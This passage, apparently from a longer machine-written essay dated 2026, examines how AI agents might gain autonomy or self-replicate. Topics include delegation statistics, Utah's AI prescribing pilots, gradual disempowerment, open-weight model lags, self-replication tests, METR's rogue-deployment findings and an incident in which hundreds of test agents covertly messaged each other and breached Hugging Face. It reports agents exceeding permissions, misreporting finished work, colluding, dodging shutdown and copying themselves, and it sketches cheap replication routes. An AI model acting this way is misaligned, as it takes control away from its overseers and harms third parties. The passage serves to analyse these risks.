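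The 80% figure measures how much work Claude does, not how much authority it has. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a chip, have written nearly all machine code for decades, and nobody has lost control to them. But a compiler follows fixed rules, while Claude chooses how to solve a problem, so its code needs a kind of checking that a compiler's output doesn't. People at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on and which results to believe.

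Anthropic's staff also step in less often. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged the results. An agent that fails at about a quarter of such tasks still needs supervision. But if the success rate keeps rising, checks that are necessary today will start to look like a waste of expensive staff time.

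Evidence that people lose their skills is weaker. Anthropic quotes one employee who hadn't written any code for about five months, and another who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are anecdotes from people who chose to share them, and the employee who stopped writing code could presumably start again.

Medicine offers better evidence. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. It counted only examinations that doctors did without the AI. Doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so the drop may have had other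 causes, but if the AI was responsible, skills can fade within months.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that gives an AI system authority in stages. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the system, from the company Nolla Health, may write new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after prescriptions are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

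Utah already had a pilot with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports 191 approved drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control. The figures for physician review come from Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

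| | Doctronic (agreement of January 2026) | Nolla Health (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | Whether to renew a prescription | Whether to write a new one, and for what |
| Medicines | 191 common drugs | A short list of acne treatments |
| Physician checks beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician checks afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
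| Error rate that a spotless record would rule out | Above 0.24% | Above 0.6% |

The last row uses a statistical rule of thumb. If reviewers find no errors in n cases, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n.

The newer pilot lets the AI make a bigger decision after less than half as much checking. This could be the kind of drift the insurer went through, with each pilot making the next one seem normal. It could also be a sensible judgment about risk, since a poor choice of acne cream does far less harm than a wrongly renewed psychiatric drug. Utah also had some evidence by then. The law firm Hooper Lundy summarises a comparison of the Doctronic system's decisions with those of supervising clinicians, in which reported incidents ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

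Whether the reviewing physicians would notice a mistake matters more than the number of patients in deciding which explanation is right. If they noticed errors only as often as Anthropic's testers noticed dangerous commands, an AI that made a serious mistake with one patient in a hundred would have about an even chance of finishing all 500 reviews with a clean record. Physicians should do much better, because they have relevant training and are accountable for their patients. The state could test this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue and counting how many the physicians stop before anything reaches a pharmacy.

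A drop in review times from two minutes to ten seconds would suggest that the checks had become a formality. The state could ask a second physician to choose a treatment without seeing the AI's choice, since a reviewer who sees it first may go along with it. It could also record how often patients come back with side effects.

Trust based on evidence should also be able to shrink. If the company changes its model, or a review finds a serious error, a physician should go back to approving every prescription in the pilot. A weekly sample may be too small to trigger this quickly. If 1% of prescriptions contain an error, a weekly sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including one.

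The Doctronic pilot has already met resistance. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* reports that the board wanted the pilot stopped. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, and promised to involve the board more. This was a good answer about the current phase, but less reassuring about later ones, when physicians would no longer review every renewal beforehand. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, accepts that renewals may look like a modest step but urges wariness because they may preview how AI enters the rest of medicine. By October the state had added three more pilots, including one for pelvic floor therapy,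 according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

Utah's best protection against drift may be the time limit in its contract. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla Health's permission to twelve months unless the parties decide to extend it. The insurer's arrangement with its agent, like most delegation inside companies, would continue until somebody decided to end it. Taking the authority back would also be easy at present, because Utah still has plenty of doctors who can prescribe acne cream.

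### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar argument to whole societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because of voting and consumer choice. The less visible but more important reason, they think, is that these institutions can't function without human work.

A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has to keep many of them reasonably content. Officials can also refuse a monstrous order. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things people want. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, so they could not spread if they were too destructive.

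If AI does most of the work, these institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to write laws that few people could understand. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose influence. In the extreme version, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

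Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another would only move the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes, and the companies would use their profits to influence the state. Competition puts any company or country that holds back at a disadvantage. They argue that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and lead to human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

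Full autonomy could arrive this way even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none rebelled, escaped or copied itself. This scenario is harder for a safety test to detect, because there may be no misbehaving system to find.

The argument explains well why ordinary people could lose influence, but it is much weaker on why the people who own and run the AI systems would lose it too. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* focuses on this gap. He argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and these leaders are few enough to reach an agreement. He therefore expects power to end up with a small elite, unless the AI systems are misaligned. He guesses that universal disempowerment by well-aligned systems is about a tenth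 as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned systems.

One answer to Davidson is that people can own something without controlling it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. Property also depends on a state that enforces it, and someone who loses their investments can't fall back on a job if there are no jobs. But the comparison with kings is flawed as an example of unnoticed change, because English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, a beheading and a revolution.

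Davidson also objects that handing decisions to AI can be good for people if the AI is well aligned and more competent than they are. This is right for many decisions, so a rule against all delegation would be foolish. But the argument depends on knowing that the system is well aligned, and on being able to correct the mistake if it isn't.

He adds that a slow problem leaves time to respond, so much of the work can wait until people understand the problem better. The insurer's experience suggests that the remedy can become more expensive during that time, even if slow change makes the problem easier to notice. Its managers could have reversed course cheaply in the first year, but they had little reason to do so then, and by the time they had a reason, it was expensive.

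In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the ways people fight back, such as political movements and open conflict. He also argues that even the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt society before such AI arrives. Gradual disempowerment would then be much less smooth than in their scenario.

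He is surely right that people will resist. The Utah Medical Licensing Board objected within months, over prescription renewals. But resistance also has to succeed, and the board didn't stop the state from approving more pilots. Most people would lose their influence whether it went to machines or to a few dozen executives, so the dispute between Davidson and Kulveit's side also matters less to them than it seems to.

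### Most delegation is still easy to undo

Most agents today have narrow jobs. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions that agents took through its public service for developers. It found that 80% had some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% had some human involvement. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

These figures are probably too favourable, because Claude did the classification and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%). Even 0.8% of a million is about 8,000 irreversible actions, although most were probably no more serious than an email to a customer.

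The models' limits also slow delegation. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to choose. The company showed its models the first part of real research sessions and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. The best model's suggestion won 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, but the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time when the researcher's move had been strong. An employer that cares about quality therefore still has a reason to keep skilled people. That reason will weaken as the models improve. Five months earlier, the best model had won only 51% of the time when the researcher had taken a wrong turn.

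Depending on AI in general is also different from depending on one system. The insurer may be unable to do without agents, but it could replace a faulty one with a competitor's, perhaps within weeks. This distinction matters for self-replication because the danger comes from a particular system that people can't stop. Competition between suppliers can make developers less careful, but here it helps customers. It helps less if the rival agents share the same fault, or if only the old agent has access to years of the company's records.

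### From starting helpers to renting computers

Delegating tasks like these does not give an agent permission to self-replicate. An agent that settles claims or prescribes acne cream doesn't need a second computer under its own control, and a customer loses nothing by refusing it one. People could easily delegate broadly without allowing self-replication if they granted permissions one at a time and considered how they combined. But an agent could collect the necessary permissions from several people, none of whom meant to let it replicate.

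Agents already start other agents, and at Anthropic they hand over hours of work to one another. A company that had to approve each helper would soon tire of it, as Claude Code's users tired of approving commands. Another department might give the same agent a cloud computing budget so that large jobs don't have to wait. At $2 per chip-hour, $5,000 a month would keep three chips running around the clock. Someone might then ask the agent to keep a service online at all times. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, it could then install a copy of itself on a rented machine and keep paying for it without breaking a rule.

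The company would still control such a copy, because it would appear on the cloud bill and the company could cancel the account. An agent based on a closed model would also depend on the model's developer for every response. The risk is that nobody reads the bill, or that by the time somebody does, other parts of the business rely on the copy.

Some customers already grant similar permissions. The agent actions that Anthropic examined included sending meeting reminders, booking restaurants and trading cryptocurrency for profit, although the company couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Customers can normally withdraw such access, but until they do, an agent with an email address and a way to pay has much of what it needs to rent a server.

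A small request can lead to much wider access. Anthropic recounts an internal incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the attempt. A person who approves 97% of requests might well have let it through, and full control would normally include the power to rent more machines.

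Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and companies could start by tracking their own agents' spending. Companies could also keep the right to start agents separate from the right to pay for computers, and give both an expiry date, as Utah did with its prescriptions. A copy would then shut down after, say, 90 days unless a named person renewed it. That person might renew it without checking, but it is easier to consider four requests a year seriously than fifty in an afternoon.

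## Who besides the leading developers could release a self-replicating AI?

Expiry dates and spending limits work only if an agent's owner wants them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without either and tell it to copy itself. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind never gave their agents full autonomy, any other company that publishes a capable model, and anyone who downloads it, could still choose to do so.

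### What a developer gives up with the weights

A company that keeps its weights private can watch how people use the model, block dangerous requests, ban customers, repair safeguards that fail and withdraw the model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK's AI Security Institute, a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which people who have the weights can often undo easily.

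Some recent models have few effective safeguards to remove. When the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of hacking and risky biology tasks, it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its successor, GLM-5.3, has some safeguards, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's maker, Z.ai, so they had an interest in the comparison. But AISI's testers also got past the occasional refusals of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by trying the hacking tasks again a few times.

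### How long does a head start last?

Open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones in early December 2026, by one calculation. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. In May, Epoch AI, a research group, had put the average lag in general ability at four months.

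Hacking skill matters more for self-replication, and open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones there. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi performed about as well on long hacking tasks as a closed model from June.

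| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Long hacking tasks | About 5 months, from June to the release of the weights in November |

The shorter estimates may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which would explain the difference. As Raschka notes, the leading companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they never released, which would make their real lead longer.

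If a leading company denies its own agents some freedom, other people will be able to grant it to an equally capable model roughly three to seven months later. Refusing to develop stronger models at all would probably delay this longer, since open-weight developers learn a good deal from the leaders, but that isn't part of the restraint argument.

Even a lead of a few months can be useful to defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software by the time GLM-5.3 arrived with comparable skills about five months later.

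Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and the fix can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October study in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to build working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. So many serious flaws came to light that month that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered his earlier view of the danger. He thought more people were now working on fixes, and took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was responding.

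Open-weight models help defenders too. A hospital or bank can run one on its own network without sending data outside, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. These benefits are a strong reason not to ban such models altogether. But defenders who already have a stronger closed model gain relatively little from an open one. The people who gain most are those the leading companies turned away or never considered, including criminals.

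In Palisade's replication tests, Claude Opus 4.6 made working copies about five times as often as Opus 4.5, which came out only three months earlier. AISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and with Opus 4.5 on long ones. By December, Kimi had matched a closed model released four months after Opus 4.6. So anyone can probably now download a model with the skills of Opus 4.6, and unlike Opus, that model would have access to its own weights.

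Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so running it takes at least fourteen 80-gigabyte chips, even at one byte per parameter. Renting them at $2 an hour per chip would cost about $670 a day. Amazon can't recall the weights, but whoever rents out the chips can still cut off the customer. Models that fit on a home computer's graphics card take longer to catch up with the leading models, but Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that they did so within a year or less.

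### People who set agents loose on purpose

The restraint argument assumes that people who control AI systems don't want them to be uncontrollable, but some people do want this, or at least say they do.

In April 2023, an anonymous user gave Auto-GPT, a free harness for OpenAI's models, goals that included destroying humanity. The resulting agent, ChaosGPT, searched the web for powerful nuclear weapons, tried to recruit another AI agent, which declined, and posted threats on Twitter until its account disappeared. It did no real damage, and OpenAI could have cut it off at any time, but someone had tried this within weeks of GPT-4's release, apparently for entertainment.

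OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular in late January 2026, has much more practical uses. It gives a model lasting memory, a schedule, messaging accounts and the ability to run commands. Its fans called it artificial general intelligence. Its agents supposedly had their own social network, Moltbook, but readers often couldn't tell which posts people had written or prompted.

The agents' behaviour was less impressive. *Agents of Chaos* describes 16 case studies, half of which involved harm, from an experiment in which researchers gave OpenClaw agents real tools from 2 to 22 February 2026. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some reported finishing jobs they hadn't finished. A separate safety audit found them generally consistent on tasks that tested reliability. Most failures came when instructions were vague or goals open-ended, which is a poor sign for an agent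 meant to run unattended for months.

Automaton, an open-source project by Sigil Wen's Conway Research, aims to make AI agents independent. Its description on the software site GitHub calls it "the first AI that can earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve". According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a person gives the agent a cryptocurrency wallet, which it can use to rent computers, buy web addresses and pay for its inference. It can also edit its own code, and nobody has to approve each step. An agent that runs out of money shuts down. COAI Research's *Position* treats the project as a step towards gradual disempowerment.

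These claims concern what the software permits, but it is harder for agents to fund themselves. A March 2026 essay, *Personality self-replicators*, describes agents trying to do so through prediction markets, odd jobs and newly invented cryptocurrencies. Many fail and some succeed, though the essay warns that hype is very difficult to separate from reality. It also concludes that Moltbunker, a project that promised agents a network of computers where they could copy themselves without any company in control, is probably a cryptocurrency scam.

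An agent wouldn't have to earn much, though. In AISI's hacking tests, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An agent that used that many tokens each month, on a $5 server, would need $6 to $90 a month to keep running. A copy that rented its own data-centre chip at $2 an hour would need $1,440 a month. Donations or a few small scams could cover the smaller sums.

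Automaton's builders present its ability to act without human approval as the main attraction, which is good evidence that some developers want agents to operate independently. Automaton is only weak evidence that agents can do so.

### Copying the personality and leaving the model behind

Such cheap agents can copy themselves without moving any model weights. Each OpenClaw agent is distinguished from others by a handful of text files that describe its character, instructions and memories. *Personality self-replicators* puts their size at about 50 kilobytes, roughly a millionth the size of the Qwen model that copied itself in Palisade's experiment. An agent can copy itself by putting these files on a new server, installing OpenClaw there and starting it. The second agent has the same personality and goals, and both still depend on a provider's model.

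In the essay's harmless example, Alice asks her agent to copy itself to a rented server, and it does so through her account while she sleeps. The danger begins when nobody is monitoring the copies, or when nobody in particular owns the server. Selection could also make the copies better at surviving, even if the underlying model stays the same, because their files can change easily. The essay predicts fraud, spam and wasted computing power, and compares the threat to computer viruses rather than to an AI takeover.

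When a provider closes an account, it stops every copy of the AI that uses that account, however many servers the copies run on. Providers may also be able to recognise the copies. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an OpenClaw agent reads the file that describes its identity at the start of every session. Copies of one agent would therefore keep sending the provider much the same text. Copies that rewrote their files would be harder to recognise.

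Hosting companies can also shut down the servers, and payment companies can freeze the money. Security researchers can look for flaws in the harness, like those many people found in OpenClaw. The effects of these measures may not last. In 2021 police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop Emotet, which was conventional malware, but it was spreading again within a year.

The main weakness of relying on model providers to stop personality self-replicators is that an agent can switch providers. In March 2026 only the most advanced models could keep an agent going for long, so a few companies acting together could have stopped most of the copies. Now any company with enough chips can host Kimi K3.1 Pro, and some may not check closely what their customers run. Providers could not cut off an agent that moved to an open-weight model on hardware it had rented or stolen. They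 can therefore do more against these agents now than they are likely to be able to do in a year or two.

### What would criminals gain?

Criminals have a clearer motive than hobbyists. Guan and colleagues argue that attackers used to face a trade-off. Skilled hackers could adapt an attack to one target, but their time was expensive, so they concentrated on valuable victims. Ordinary worms were cheap to spread but couldn't adapt. An AI worm running on stolen computers could adapt to each target and still be cheap to spread.

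Suppose an expert charges $500 to plan an attack, and attacking a small firm yields $200 on average. Attackers will leave small firms alone because the plan costs more than the attack brings in. If a worm does the planning for free, those firms become worth attacking.

Stolen chips aren't free, because the thief could use them for something else, such as mining cryptocurrency, which criminals have done on hijacked computers for years. A thief who could rent out a stolen data-centre chip at half the normal price would earn $24 a day, so a worm would have to earn more than that to be the better use. At AISI's prices, computing power wasn't a large part of the cost of an attack, so the greater attraction of stolen chips may be that no company can read the worm's requests or refuse them.

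Ordinary methods often take even less effort. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) writes that attackers don't do extra work unless somebody forces them to, and that they still make plenty of money from flaws that are years old. He had seen criminals use AI for fraudulent emails, cloned websites and parts of attacks, but had seen little sign that they routinely used it to discover new flaws. This explains why criminals haven't bothered with AI worms so far, but Sanabria expects them to adopt AI quickly if it becomes good enough to do the whole job.

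In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could limit the ability to carry out such attacks to well-meaning people.

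### Can open-weight models finish a long job?

For most of 2026, open-weight models had trouble staying on track in long tasks, which was a good reason to worry less. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. The difference matters for self-replication because an agent that can't follow a long plan will also struggle to rent machines, install copies and cover its tracks.

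Kimi K3.1 Pro has since weakened this argument. According to AISI, it was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest network. Zhou and Freeman found that the small models that could hide on cheap devices still make mistakes when they have to combine all the steps. So for now, the open-weight models most capable of spreading also need the most conspicuous hardware.

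## Could AI systems take an independence nobody gave them?

An AI system might also start copying itself even if nobody decided to release it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), an early argument for expecting this, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro claimed that even a robot built to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off, break into other machines and copy itself. Nobody would have to program this behaviour, because the robot can't win games while it is off, and more computing power should help it win more of them.

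The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, including staying in operation and gaining resources. An AI system trying to cure malaria and one trying to make paperclips could both use money, and both would fail if somebody switched them off too early.

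Suppose an agent's situation can end in ten ways, one in which somebody switches it off and nine that it can reach only if it keeps running. If its goal ranks the ten endings at random, there is a 90% chance that its favourite is one of the nine, which gives it a reason to stay on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). But their theorems concern agents that always choose the best available action, and Turner has since warned against using them to predict what trained models will do. Developers also don't pick goals at random, and a company can deliberately aim for models that accept shutdown.

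### Do trained models have long-term goals?

The main objection to instrumental convergence is that it assumes long-term goals, which a trained model need not have. Suppose an agent has a two-hour job and a 0.1% chance of being switched off before it finishes. A backup copy would raise its chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points, and making the copy would take time and might get the agent stopped. But an agent with a ten-year goal and a 20% chance of shutdown each year has only an 11% chance of lasting long enough, so making a copy would be worth considerable time and risk.

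Most of today's agents are given limited tasks. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could build very advanced AI by combining services that each do a limited task with limited time and resources. None of these services would need goals that extend beyond its own task.

One reply is that companies are training models to work longer and give up less easily, because customers want agents that can finish big projects. Joe Carlsmith adds in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that a model could acquire longer-term goals by accident, since training may not penalise them if the model does its tasks well. A short-term goal can also be enough, because an agent that can't finish a task within its permissions has a reason to exceed them. Most of the evidence from 2026 fits this last reply.

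### Tests in which nobody asks for copies

Early tests of propensity relied on conflicts that researchers staged. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, published in December 2024, researchers at Apollo Research gave models a goal in strongly worded prompts. The models then discovered that the developer planned to replace them and that they could apparently copy their weights to another server. OpenAI reported that in 2% of such cases, its o1 model tried to copy fake weights that it took to be its own.

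Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on more ordinary work. Each model ran as an agent on a cluster, a group of computers that share jobs, and looked after an online service that it was part of. The instructions never mentioned copying. In the first scenario, requests piled up and the agent had to bring its workload back to a healthy level. In the second, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. Each model had ten trials per scenario.

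Zhang and colleagues measured overuse in two ways. The overuse rate is the share of trials in which an agent made more copies than the task required. Despite its name, the aggregate overuse count is the total number of copies made over all ten trials, including those the task required. In the first scenario the task apparently required two new copies, so a model that behaved perfectly in all ten trials still had a count of 20.

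| Model | Busy service: overuse rate | Busy service: copies in ten trials | Threatened service: overuse rate | Threatened service: copies in ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 66 | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 80% | 38 | 70% | 42 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 100% | 44 | 40% | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 20 | 80% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38 | 60% | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 20 | 70% | 62 |
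| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 20 | 90% | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 11 | 0% | 0 |

Over half of the 21 models showed what Zhang and colleagues call a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. But a model's behaviour in one scenario did not reliably predict its behaviour in the other. Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many copies for the busy service and nearly always did so for the threatened one, while Qwen2.5-72B did the reverse. GPT-4o made most of its copies for the busy service in one trial. It stayed within the limit in the other nine, making at most 18 copies in total, so it must have made at least 20 in the tenth.

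The paper's data don't support some of its conclusions. Zhang and colleagues combine the two measures into a risk score and report that reasoning before acting made Qwen3-32B safer in the second scenario, lowering its score from 0.85 to 0.70. But under their formula, a model with a 40% overuse rate can't score above 0.70. The two scores seem to be swapped, and the overuse rates suggest that reasoning made the model less safe in that scenario.

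Zhang and colleagues also ran the busy-service test with an added rule against using any of the cluster's resources. They write that the Claude models then stopped replicating. Their table shows this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it shows Claude Sonnet 4 still replicating in every trial. When they also told agents that failure would mean shutdown, OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in three of ten trials instead of two. They treat this as a sign that a threat to an agent's survival can override a rule, but one extra replication could easily be chance.

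### Is making too many copies a bid for freedom?

Most of the overuse in these tests looks like the mistake an engineer makes by wasting money on six copies of an overloaded service when two would do. The number of copies needed was uncertain, and the agents faced no penalty for starting extra ones. All the copies stayed on the cluster the agents were supposed to manage, where an administrator could have listed and deleted them. The closed models ran on their developers' servers throughout, so a "copy" of Claude contained none of Claude's weights.

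The second scenario comes closer to testing self-preservation, because the best way for the agent to succeed was to set up a separate installation that the automatic process wouldn't touch. Zhang and colleagues call this an escape. But they had told the agent that its primary mission was to keep the service running, so an agent that "escaped" was following its instructions.

The results are still useful because a careless agent could cause trouble without aiming for independence. An operator who tells an agent to keep a service available may not expect it to work around the process that was shutting the service down. But the experiment didn't test whether an agent would keep making copies after finishing its task, or put them where its operator couldn't reach them, as one seeking independence presumably would.

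### Agents inside four AI companies

METR looked for such behaviour inside the companies that build AI agents, where the agents have the most access. For its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information about how staff used them. METR found it plausible that these agents could have started a small rogue deployment and would have had a reason to. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

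The motive METR had in mind was finishing a task, or appearing to finish it. Agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to do so. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use an older OpenAI model, but the account it had been given was out of credit. It found somebody online offering a different model for free and used that instead. An agent short of computing power could start a rogue deployment for much the same reason. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

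METR tested what agents could do with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. One of its researchers also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude. According to 80,000 Hours, he found that an agent might be able to secretly set up enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model. He thought the company would catch a misbehaving Claude within days, or weeks at most.

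The agents' poor judgment was a large part of the protection. The researcher collected 16 strategies that would defeat Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that wouldn't, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days and $5,000 to make money, and it made nothing in any of four runs. An agent trying to steal its own weights would also have needed two people to approve access at Anthropic or OpenAI.

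METR gave little weight to benchmarks of propensity and to staged demonstrations, which would presumably include tests like Zhang and colleagues'. It based its conclusions about motive on its collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The collection draws on more than 100 cases of cheating in METR's own tasks, 24 incidents from public documents and two that companies shared anonymously. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models. Anthropic publishes more of this material than its rivals do, so the collection can't be used to tell whose agents misbehave most.

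These exclusions make the finding about motive more convincing, because nobody had written a script in which the agent was supposed to rebel. But the report covers only four companies over two months, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the following months.

### How a security test reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and said that any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure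 the most its models could do. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to be unable to communicate with each other.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents went on to discuss with one another.

Agents had started leaving messages two months earlier, in training. On 12 May an agent couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note on an internal service that supplied agents with software packages, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by the end of the month some were using the service to get onto the internet. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to the ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop. On 4 July the agents' messages and other activity overloaded the service,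 and it went down. OpenAI then fixed the flaws it had found, switched to a fresh copy of the service with no messages on it, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

By the next day, agents had found new ways to leave each other messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and over the following days about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw. They worked out that Hugging Face might have material about the test, and on 10 July one of them found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online.

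Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack that followed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the public models, datasets or apps on its site.

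Nobody had told the agents to communicate, go online or attack another company. Many recognised this, and one wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found one agent that refused to join because the activity was malicious, and another that avoided the most destructive steps but kept using stolen credentials. But over 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for a few hours joined in.

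### What were the agents after?

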